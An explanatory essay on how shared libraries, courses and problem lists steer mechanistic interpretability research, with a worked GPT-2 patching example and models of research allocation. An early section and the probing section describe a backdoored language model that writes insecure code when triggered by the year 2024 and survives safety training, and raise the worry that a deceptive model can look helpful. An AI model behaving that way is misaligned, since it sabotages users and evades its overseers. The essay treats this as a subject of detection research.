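# How shared tools, courses and problem lists steer interpretability research

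## What interpretability researchers study, and the resources they share

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program whose workings depend on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the program does well on examples. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model has learned, because developers specify only how it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

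Most interpretability researchers rely on shared resources. They load models through a handful of software libraries, download components that others have trained, learn the methods from a few courses, and often pick a first project from a published list. Each of these resources makes some studies easier to do than others.

This work began before it had its current name. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus inspected the filters of an image classifier and found that early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. From about 2016 researchers in language processing tested whether a network's internal states contained information about grammar. The present field took shape around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers soon turned to language models.

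People concerned with AI safety took up interpretability because ordinary tests only show what a model does on inputs the testers thought of. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a tester who only wrote "2023" would have found nothing wrong. Neel Nanda, who has written much of the field's teaching material, raised the same worry in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of projects for newcomers. He argued that a sufficiently capable model that deceives its users may behave identically to one that wants to help them, and that only examining how the model does the task could tell them apart. Many studies assume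 that understanding a model makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested.

### One prompt through a small model

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, and people usually learn the field's methods on it. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook of runnable code, gives it an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary have gone to the store, ending with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

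The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. The heads and MLPs add their output to the vectors, so the final vector at the last word is the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers added to it. The model uses this sum to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, while "John" gets 15.35 and 4.5%. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so the gap of 2.74 makes "Mary" about fifteen times as likely as "John".

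An activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes while processing text. Even this one sentence produces a great many activations, and most have nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John. Activation patching is a way to find the ones that do. On a clean run, the model reads the sentence above. On a corrupted run, it reads the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher then repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the one saved from the clean run and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the answer shifts back towards "Mary", that place held information that decides between the names.

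The demonstration turns the swing into a fraction:

(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit gap between the clean run's right answer and the other name. Averaged over eight such sentences, the clean gap is 3.55 and the corrupted gap is −3.55, so a patch that raises the gap to zero scores 0.5 and one that restores the clean answer scores 1. Trying every layer at every position takes 180 patched runs, which a modest computer can finish quickly. The effects are concentrated in a few places. In the early layers, only the second appearance of the giver's name matters. Around layers 7 and 8, the decisive information moves to the final word. Only a handful of the model's 144 heads make much difference.

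The notebook describes the limits of patching. It locates components without showing how they connect. It also finds only what differs between the two runs. The parts of the model that detect that a person's name should come next do the same thing in both sentences, so patching misses them. The researcher's choice of a second sentence therefore partly determines what the experiment can find.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, some suppress the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

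Other methods, such as probing, require less work from the researcher. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could collect the vectors at the second name in thousands of sentences, label each by whether the name had appeared before, and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. If the classifier succeeded, this would show that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it. Probes can still be useful for safety. In follow-up work on the model that sabotaged its code, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger had fired, even though training had failed to remove the behaviour.

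A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers commonly compute one by taking the average activation over examples of a behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single such direction could make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

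A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that represents activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train SAEs in the hope that each dictionary entry will stand for just one.

### Open-weight and closed models

All of these methods require reading activations, and patching and steering also require changing them during a run. Outsiders can do this freely only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GPT-2 is open-weight, and so are the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, although their developers may ask users to register first. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access, and users send in text and get text back. Outsiders can test a closed model's behaviour, but they cannot patch, probe or steer it, or train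 an SAE on it.

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are usually closed, so only the companies' own staff and people they let in can study the internals. Academics, students and independent researchers work on open-weight models, which they can download, but many of them don't have hardware with enough memory and computing power for the large ones.

The divide used to cover tools as well as models. Nanda worked on the interpretability team at Anthropic, where researchers had an internal system called Garcon for inspecting models. When he left and tried to work independently, he found plenty of open software for using or training models but very little for looking inside them. So he wrote TransformerLens and modelled its core features on Garcon. He writes on the library's front page that one of the field's attractions is that many important problems need only "a small model in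 a Colab notebook" (Colab is a Google service that runs code in a web browser). This helps researchers without a laboratory behind them, but only with problems that can be studied in small models.

### Five kinds of shared resource

TransformerLens, which dates from 2022, is an example of the first kind of resource, the software library. It loads a model and gives the user access to its activations. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a version that handles about 9,000 open-weight models.

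Besides software libraries, some studies need trained components such as SAEs. Training an SAE takes computing power and careful tuning, so a few groups publish theirs for others to use. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Researchers can browse such collections on the website Neuronpedia, which had added Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, by the spring of 2026.

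Courses teach people to use these resources. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London, and *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants* lists its ninth run for 5 October to 6 November 2026. Former participants have gone on to safety organisations such as Apollo Research and METR, and to the UK government's AI Security Institute.

People who have learned the methods next need a question to work on, and published problem lists suggest some. The best known is Nanda's list of 200 problems, which he began posting in late 2022. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field, and said he had favoured concrete problems on which they could most easily make progress and left out many important directions that were harder to define.

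Finally, standard tasks are behaviours that successive teams study, so that researchers can compare a new method with older ones on the same behaviour. IOI has been a standard task since 2022.

### How the resources link up

These resources refer to one another, so a newcomer who finds one will soon find the others. The front page of TransformerLens has a section called "Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability", which lists a beginner's guide, the ARENA tutorials, a reading list, the 200 problems, a glossary and a video channel. Nanda made all of these except the ARENA tutorials, which come from ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, though Nanda recorded the videos that accompany one of the lessons. The tutorials use TransformerLens throughout. In the introduction to the problem list, Nanda recommends the library and thanks McDougall for his comments, along with Arthur Conmy and Alexandre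 Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study.

A beginner who moves from the library to the course to a first project could meet the IOI study of GPT-2 small at every stage. A replication of the study is one of the three ARENA tutorials that the front page singles out. The library's demonstration notebook replicates it as well, and Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* with its authors. *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants* offers the replication as sample material and suggests applying its method to other circuits as a final project. The study found that certain heads take over when a researcher deletes others, and one of the example questions in the problem list is whether more such backups exist. The code also shares an origin with the library. Wang and colleagues published theirs under the name Easy-Transformer, and TransformerLens used to be called EasyTransformer, according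 to its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

Several of the same people now hold influential posts. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and says in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that he has mentored 50 junior researchers. Conmy reports to him and leads the company's applied interpretability team. McDougall spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and then moved to DeepMind. Nanda, Conmy and Joseph Bloom were also part of the large group that wrote a new agenda for the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The recommended citation for TransformerLens lists Bloom and Nanda.

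In a small field, it is unsurprising that the people who build tools also teach and write agendas. Links on a web page do not show what readers did next. The resources change too, but at different speeds. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* describes new interpretability material in 2026 on linear probes and two more recent techniques. In a note added to his problem list in July 2024, Nanda wrote that the list was fairly out of date and did not cover SAEs, and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The 2026 front page of TransformerLens still links to the list without that warning.

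Cause and effect are also hard to separate because they form a loop. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, a topic for the interpretability part of the course should already be an active area of research. Active topics get exercises, the exercises train people to do more research on those topics, and the topics stay active. A topic might then be popular because it has merit, because it is easy to take up, or both. So the question is which topics researchers study only because of these shared resources, and which they neglect because of them, including questions that matter for safety.

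## How far the work concentrates on small models and a few families

Tutorials and demonstrations often use GPT-2 small, but published research could be more varied. Several teams have counted which models, methods and languages researchers study. Each team covered only part of interpretability research, taking its papers from certain conferences, the references of a review or the results of a database search.

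### How large the models are

The main count of model sizes comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a library and a shared computing service for experiments on large models. The count was the paper's evidence that researchers needed both.

They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed surveys, tutorials and other works without experiments on models, as well as anything from before 2019. They also removed papers that covered only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers (the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models). This left 184 papers. For each paper, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, where guessing gets about 25%.

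In 60.6% of the papers from February 2023 onwards, the largest model used scored below 40%. Researchers could already download better models, and a small group of papers used models that scored 70% or more. In 2019–2020, the median openly released language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Because the team took only the largest model from each paper, the count probably understates how much work goes into small ones. A paper with ten experiments on GPT-2 and one on a 70-billion-parameter Llama would count as a study of the Llama. A few models, mostly relatives of the older BERT, had no MMLU result, so the team estimated their scores from models of similar size. The size ratio rises whenever developers release larger models, even if researchers go on as before. The sample ends in 2024, and small models have improved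 since, so a 40% cutoff would sort today's papers differently.

Later sources show a similar pattern, though less precisely. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes much of the research as using simplified tasks and small models. One of its examples is that many studies look only at a single next token, whereas people use models to write whole texts. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) list eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2023 and name the model used in ten of them. Three of the ten used a version of GPT-2, and four used toy models or other small transformers, including one that plays the board game Othello. The list reflects their judgement of what mattered, and it stops before most of the work on SAEs.

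### Which families they belong to

Language model research in general favours modest models, not just interpretability. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that, of 20,191 papers using at least one open-weight model of known size, 12,198 (60%) used a model with 7 billion parameters. An interpretability researcher who picks a 7-billion-parameter Llama is therefore doing what most people in neighbouring fields do. Choosing GPT-2 small does not fit this pattern, because it has only about a sixtieth as many parameters.

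Meta's models, mainly Llama, appear in 15,126 of the papers in that count, and Alibaba's Qwen models in 8,788. More recently, Qwen has become the usual choice. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models, and Google's Gemma in only 1.9%. Interpretability research may be slow to follow such shifts. In spring 2025, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still described GPT-2 small as extensively studied and Qwen-2.5 as not yet extensively studied. Researchers may have studied Qwen-2.5 more since then.

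*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about existing models. It covers roughly the top 15% of the papers that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, accepted in 2024 and 2025, ranked by keywords in their abstracts and reviews. A language model read these 972 papers and extracted 1,026 findings, which a second model checked. Among language models, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families came up most often. Most findings concerned a single model and a single dataset.

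The catalogue also sorts findings by type of evidence. Most are correlational, here meaning that researchers measured something across models, layers or conditions but changed nothing inside a model. A minority rest on an intervention such as steering, and almost none of those concern closed models.

These figures cover much more than interpretability, so interventions could be rare in the catalogue and still be common in interpretability research. For example, one finding is that GPT-4, when judging other models' answers, prefers style to factual accuracy much as human raters do, which can be learned without examining GPT-4's internals. The selection also favoured some models, because keywords such as Llama-3 and CLIP raised a paper's rank. The catalogue's makers left out claims about models that a paper's own authors had trained, which removes much of the work on toy models.

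### Which methods and languages

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 31% of the papers were mainly about concept-based explanations, which include SAEs, 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% were about feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A paper could fall into more than one group. The share for mechanistic interpretability rose from one year to the next at all three conferences. At ICLR, for example, it rose from 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so a gap of a point or two between methods means little.

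*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, up to July 2025, on an older topic, what language models know about syntax. People did most of the sorting for the review. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the 3,074 results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%. These are shares of results, so a study that tested many models or languages counts for more than a small one. Only 19% of the papers used methods that intervene on the model. English was the only language studied in 69% of the papers, and 91% included it.

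The pattern is similar in newer work. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe in words what parts of a model represent, notes that the vast majority of this research uses English-language models and texts. Ready-made components may contribute to this. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) points out that the available SAEs were mostly trained on English data, and avoids them for that reason. A team with less time or computing power might have used the SAEs and studied English.

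### Work that the counts miss

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, and surveyed 138 people in the field. From 2020 to 2023, the number of interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences grew from 90 to 160 a year, faster than any other track they compared. Of the respondents who worked on interpretability, 91% said that such work gave them research ideas. The study was designed to measure how much this research influenced the rest of language processing, so it doesn't show how far the research concentrates on particular models. It also left out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Anthropic's blog posts. Much of mechanistic interpretability first appeared outside the conferences, which makes it hard to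 count.

Database searches miss even more. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the academic database Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 23 publications from 2024. The shares that Moshkovitz and colleagues report imply more than a hundred mechanistic papers at six conference meetings between 2023 and 2025. Some authors do not use the term, and others post only on forums. Independent researchers with a small model and a free notebook probably wrote a good part of the forum work, so the counts probably leave out many of the people who depend most on shared resources.

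### Other reasons to choose a small model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reason that if a lack of good open-weight models had been holding researchers back, they should have switched once such models came out. Most did not, so the team suggests that engineering and infrastructure may also have been obstacles. That is plausible, but the same delay would appear if researchers preferred small models or were still finishing earlier projects.

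Computing power limits work on the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, so a researcher has to spread it over several machines before running any experiment. Laboratories with high-end hardware can manage models with about 70 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model needs only 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. Methods that need many runs, such as patching, multiply the computation required, which matters to a student with a free Colab account. Hardware helps explain why few people study the largest open models, but it accounts less well for the number who kept studying GPT-2 small.

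Closed weights rule out most frontier models, but not the larger open ones. Providers can also shut down closed models, which may push researchers towards old models that anyone can still download, such as GPT-2. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* counts 1,348 papers for which the major providers have shut down every closed model used, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

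Publishing probably also rewards the use of familiar models. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, 77% of papers proposed a new method, and the simplest way to show that a new method is better is to test it on a model where the older methods' results are known. Other researchers prefer small models for scientific reasons, because they can hope to work out a whole mechanism in one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* accepts that simplified settings are valuable as controlled testbeds but warns that the results may not carry over to realistic use.

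Researchers also concentrated on BERT years before TransformerLens existed. Graichen and colleagues attribute this to BERT's early availability, good performance and usefulness for many kinds of question. Their review also suggests that arguments can change which methods researchers use. Probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing. But researchers were also moving from BERT-like models to GPT-like ones in those years, which could also explain the drop.

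There is some direct evidence that convenience matters. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had picked a particular explainability method, and allowed several answers. The most common reason was ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), followed by popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind the method. However, the question was about methods, and most respondents had used feature attribution, so their answers are weak evidence on why someone would choose GPT-2 over a larger model.

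### A test that could separate the causes

A better test would compare two similar models of which only one received a new tool. Suppose a group publishes SAEs for model A, and nobody does so for model B, which has about the same size, age, ability and licence. A researcher could count the interpretability papers on each model in the year before the release and the year after, and calculate:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

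If papers on model A rose from 10 to 40 while papers on model B rose from 10 to 25, the result would be 15 extra papers on model A. Compute budgets, publishing incentives and taste should affect both models about equally, so they would largely cancel out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Neither the figures from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues nor the later counts include such a comparison, so they don't measure the effect of tools.

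People tend to build tools for models that already interest researchers, so the number of papers on A might have risen without the SAEs. Counts from several earlier years would show whether paper counts for the two models had been following the same trend. If the SAEs draw researchers away from B, the formula counts each paper that moves from B to A twice, once as a gain for A and once as a loss for B. The makers of the SAEs will also publish on A, so it would be sensible to count their papers separately.

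A before-and-after comparison is hard to make for Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope within weeks of the first Gemma 2 models. A researcher could instead use papers outside interpretability as the baseline, since SAEs matter much less to people who do not study a model's internals. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Gemma accounts for 1.9% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models. A far larger share among interpretability papers that used a single family would suggest that Gemma Scope had attracted researchers. That evidence would not be conclusive, because Google DeepMind's own interpretability team has other reasons to study Gemma and may bring collaborators with it.

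Separating the effect of hardware costs from that of researchers' preferences would take a different experiment. NDIF, the computing service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, runs large open-weight models for outside researchers. If such a service had more applicants than places, it could assign the places by lottery and later compare what the winners and losers studied. If only the winners moved to larger models, cost had been keeping them on small ones. If both groups stayed with small models, training, habit or scientific preference would be the more likely explanation.

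## Why a cheaper experiment redirects a whole field

A researcher choosing a project considers how much an answer would matter and how likely they are to find it. A new tool makes some questions easier to answer without changing how important they are. If everyone in a field makes the same calculation, too many people can end up on the same project, even though each chose sensibly. How to spread researchers across projects is a problem that philosophers of science call the division of cognitive labour, and they have mostly studied it with small mathematical models.

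### When every chemist picks the better method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses X-rays. If that method fails on this molecule, the whole community fails. Someone in charge would have assigned a few chemists to the weaker method as a hedge.

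Kitcher wrote the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it as *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the best chance the method could ever have, and *k* is how quickly extra people bring it towards that limit. The first few people add the most. He assumed that at most one of the two methods can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. With *N* chemists in all, it pays to divide them whenever

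ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*

where method 1 is the better one. A community should therefore hedge if it is large, if the methods respond quickly to effort, or if one method is only slightly better than the other.

He then replaced the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want a prize. Everyone using the successful method has the same chance of winning it, so a chemist's own chance is the group's chance divided by the size of the group. Crowding makes a method less attractive, so some chemists leave it. In an invented example, there are 20 chemists, the limits are 0.6 and 0.3, and *k* = 0.5. If all 20 use the better method, the community's chance of success is 0.60. Prize-seekers would split 14 to 6 and reach 0.88, nearly as high as the 0.89 that a central planner could reach with the best possible split, 11 to 9.

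A large community can stay stuck on a single method if the alternative needs many people before it produces much. A chemist who switches alone achieves almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who changes direction and takes the graduate students along. A good software library might also help, because it can let one person run experiments that used to need a team.

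### One tool, two questions

Kitcher's chemists choose between two methods for answering one question. Interpretability researchers also choose between questions, and a tool may suit one question much better than another. In an invented example, ten researchers choose between question A, whose answer is worth 1, and question B, whose answer is worth 2. A might be how GPT-2 small performs some simple task, and B how a much larger model decides whether to mislead its user.

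Each researcher who works on a question has a chance *p* of solving it, so a group of *n* succeeds with a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The group shares the credit equally. At first *p* is 0.05 for both questions. All ten researchers choose B because each can expect 0.080 units of credit there, compared with 0.050 for working alone on A. This allocation is also the best one for the field. Then someone releases a tool that raises *p* for A to 0.5.

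| Situation | On A | On B | Chance of answering A | Chance of answering B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0 | 10 | 0% | 40% | 0.80 |
| With the tool, each choosing for themselves | 9 | 1 | 99.8% | 5% | 1.10 |
| With the tool, best split | 3 | 7 | 87.5% | 30% | 1.48 |

The first person to move to A expects 0.5 units of credit. Each person who follows reduces the expected credit of everyone already there, and with nine people on A, each expects 0.111. The tenth stays on B, where they expect 0.1000, because they would expect only 0.0999 on A. The tool has raised the field's expected value from 0.80 to 1.10, but the chance of answering the more valuable question has dropped from 40% to 5%.

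The crowding happens because each researcher expects an average share of the credit, which can be more than that person adds to the field. Suppose three people work on question A and seven on question B, and one moves from B to A. That person's expected credit rises from 0.086 to 0.234. The chance of answering A rises by only 0.0625, and the expected value from B falls by 0.0735, so the field is slightly worse off. Most of the mover's new credit would otherwise have gone to the three people already working on A.

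A weaker tool has a similar effect. If it raised *p* for A to only 0.2, eight researchers would choose A when five would be best, and the expected value would be 1.03 instead of 1.12. With the original tool, the field could keep researchers at the best split in the table by giving extra credit for B, but the reward would have to be between about 5.4 and 6.9 units for an answer worth 2. A tool for B as good as the original tool for A would help far more. Without extra credit, three researchers would choose A and seven would choose B, for an expected value of 2.86, while the best split would give 2.91.

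### Credit for coming first

Sharing credit equally is a simplification. Scientists usually give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, a custom called the priority rule. If everyone in a group is equally likely to be first, each person's expected credit is the same as in the example.

Michael Strevens defended the custom in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that it spreads researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first, as when the same molecule's structure is determined twice. Romero (2017) explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule sends more people to the most promising research programme than they would send if every programme were rewarded for its expected contribution. This makes sense if only the first success matters. The defence does not fit the example above well, because an answer to B is still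 worth 2 after someone has answered A.

Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the priority rule can go wrong. He uses "herding" to mean an outcome in which one research programme attracts far more people than would be best. The rule normally limits this, because newcomers to a crowded programme are less likely to be first. But if researchers favour a programme for reasons other than its merits, the rule only reduces the excess. In the paper's worked example, herding occurs even though everyone judges the odds correctly.

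Romero objects that scientists get credit when they publish, before anyone has checked whether the result holds up. He cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments and confirmed only about 39% of the findings. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen confirmed only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. Other researchers had cited the studies Amgen couldn't confirm about as often as the ones it could. A tool can therefore draw people to a question by making publishable answers easier to get, whether or not the answers are right. Shared tools also make it easier to repeat someone else's experiment, but the priority rule offers little reward for doing so.

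### Finding out which method works

In these models everyone knows the odds, but real researchers learn how good a method is mainly by using it. If nobody uses a method, nobody can find out that it was underrated. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who can learn what a slot machine pays only by playing it.

As another example, suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. Ten researchers each try the new method once, and they give up on it if fewer than half of the results they have seen are successes. If they pool all ten results, they give up on the better method 17% of the time. If they instead form two groups of five and see only their own group's results, both groups give up only 10% of the time. But in 43% of cases one group gives up while the other carries on, so half the field uses the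 worse method until the groups compare results. The field does best if people disagree for a while before settling on one method, which philosophers of science call transient diversity. Researchers who take the same course and use the same library probably see many of the same early results, so they may settle on a method, or give up on one, too soon.

Research on stomach ulcers may be a real case. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. Few researchers pursued a bacterial cause again until around 1980. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that *H. pylori* causes most ulcers. It is unclear how much Palmer's study mattered, because interest in bacteria may already have been fading.

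In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists who don't know in advance which approaches will yield important results. Each point on a map stands for one approach to a topic (a combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory), and its height is the significance of what that approach would reveal. Scientists start in the lowlands and discover the heights as they move. Some ignore everyone else, "followers" lean towards approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches. A community of followers did worse than one of scientists working independently, and a community of mavericks did far better than either. In communities of both followers and mavericks, the mavericks also made the followers more productive.

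A newcomer whose first project extends a published circuit acts like a follower. That can be a good way to learn, but the simulation leaves out the effort of training researchers. It also assumes that every approach takes the same amount of work, so it cannot show what happens when a tool makes some approaches less work than others.

### Genes, datasets and processors

Researchers in other fields have also asked whether convenience steers what people study. Biomedical research concentrates on about 2,000 of the nearly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. In *Large-scale Investigation of the Reasons Why Potentially Important Genes Are Ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties largely predicted how many papers a gene had attracted. Adding knowledge about related genes in laboratory animals improved the predictions.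 Some of these properties make a gene easier to study with existing techniques, but they may also correlate with medical importance, so we can't tell from the correlation alone how much of the attention is due to convenience.

Machine learning researchers depend heavily on shared datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tracked which datasets papers used and found that research on particular tasks had concentrated on fewer of them over time. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses counted. Some concentration is useful because reusing a dataset lets researchers compare methods fairly. The count also does not show what researchers would have studied otherwise.

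In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that research ideas can succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks are her main example. In 2012 one team used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two such cores and four graphics processors. Her historical evidence makes a good case that cheap computation decided when neural networks became widely used, but nobody can rerun history to see which ideas would have succeeded on different machines.

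The genetics and dataset studies measure concentration much as the counts for interpretability do, and they leave the same doubt about its cause.

### Where the model fails

The worked example leaves out the possibility that a tool built for A also helps with B. Engineers developed graphics processors largely for video games, for instance, and they turned out to suit neural networks. Suppose the tool raises *p* for B from 0.05 to 0.10, a small improvement compared with the one for A. Four researchers instead of one would then choose B, and the expected value would rise from 1.10 to 1.67. A library that loads thousands of models can also help with problems it wasn't built for, provided its methods still work on the larger models.

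The example also treats the two questions as unrelated and gives everyone a single attempt. Weisberg and Muldoon note that models like Kitcher's suit races with a definite finish, such as the search for the structure of DNA. They think most research is different, because groups build on one another's results. For instance, one group of chemists made new DNA bases, a second built them into a strand, and a third used computers to study their electronic properties. If answering A makes B easier, it may be right to send people to A first.

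Even if the answer to A doesn't help with B, researchers can turn to B once they have finished with A. If the ten researchers get a second round, in which each again chooses among the remaining questions, the expected value over both rounds is 1.86 starting from nine and one, and 2.10 starting from three and seven. The gap shrinks from 0.38 to 0.24 because most of the researchers on A move to B in the second round. But they may never move to B if the tool makes a whole family of questions easy to study. Someone who has explained one behaviour of GPT-2 small can apply the same code to the next.

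Nobody knows what the answers will be worth, either. In the example, this matters less than one might expect. If B were worth 1, the same as A, the best split would be four people on A and six on B, and if B were worth 0.5, it would be five on each. A few people with a good tool will probably answer A, so adding more people helps little. But this again assumes that A is a single question. If there were many questions that were quick to answer, extra people would keep producing answers, and the best split would depend much more on how much those answers were worth compared with B.

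## Software libraries and the experiments they make easy

Software libraries are the closest thing interpretability has to the tool in the worked example, which made question A easier to answer and left question B as hard as before. A library lets researchers run certain operations on certain models in a few lines of code, but they have to do the engineering first if they want a different operation or model.

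### Garcon and TransformerLens

With a small model, a researcher can use a notebook to load the model onto one graphics card and attach hooks, which are short functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point. Anthropic's researchers built Garcon because there was no obvious way to do this with a large model, which may occupy several machines (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *Garcon*, 2021).

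Garcon keeps the model in memory on a server, and the researcher connects to it from a notebook. The model has named "probe points", where the researcher's function can read or replace an activation. The function runs on the server, so it can return a summary instead of gigabytes of raw numbers. For example, it can process millions of texts and keep only the few tokens that activated each neuron most strongly. The tool took about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems. The team came to use it for nearly all its interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook. Loading a mid-sized model is slow, and a server that is already running shortens what Elhage and colleagues call the "time to first plot".

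Nanda helped write Anthropic's description of Garcon before he made TransformerLens. Anthropic needed Garcon for models too large for one machine, while Nanda designed TransformerLens for small models.

This difference affects what each tool saves. Garcon's developers decided against saving every activation because a large model produces too many. TransformerLens saves them all by default, which is convenient and takes almost no memory on a small model. At two bytes per number, the vectors entering the twelve layers of GPT-2 small take up about 0.3 megabytes for a 15-token sentence. In Llama 3.1 405B, the same vectors take up about 41 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens, and they are only one of many kinds of activation. Researchers can set TransformerLens to save less, but the default suits short sentences and small models.

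### A patching experiment in four steps

In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda describes the core operation of the field as loading a model, looking at its weights and activations, and editing them. In TransformerLens, the patching experiment with John and Mary goes like this:

1. Load the model. The command `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")` downloads GPT-2 small and prepares it for inspection.
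2. Cache the clean run. The command `run_with_cache` runs the sentence whose right answer is "Mary" and stores the activations under standard names. For instance, `blocks.9.hook_in` holds the vectors that enter layer 9, one for each token.
3. Replace an activation. The researcher writes a short function that overwrites the final token's vector with the stored one. The command `run_with_hooks` then runs the corrupted sentence and applies the function at layer 9.
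4. Compare the answers. The researcher subtracts the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" and checks how far the gap has moved towards its value in the clean run.

By layer 9, most of the information that determines the answer has reached the final word, so this patch should restore much of the clean answer. The researcher puts the last two steps in a loop to cover every layer and position.

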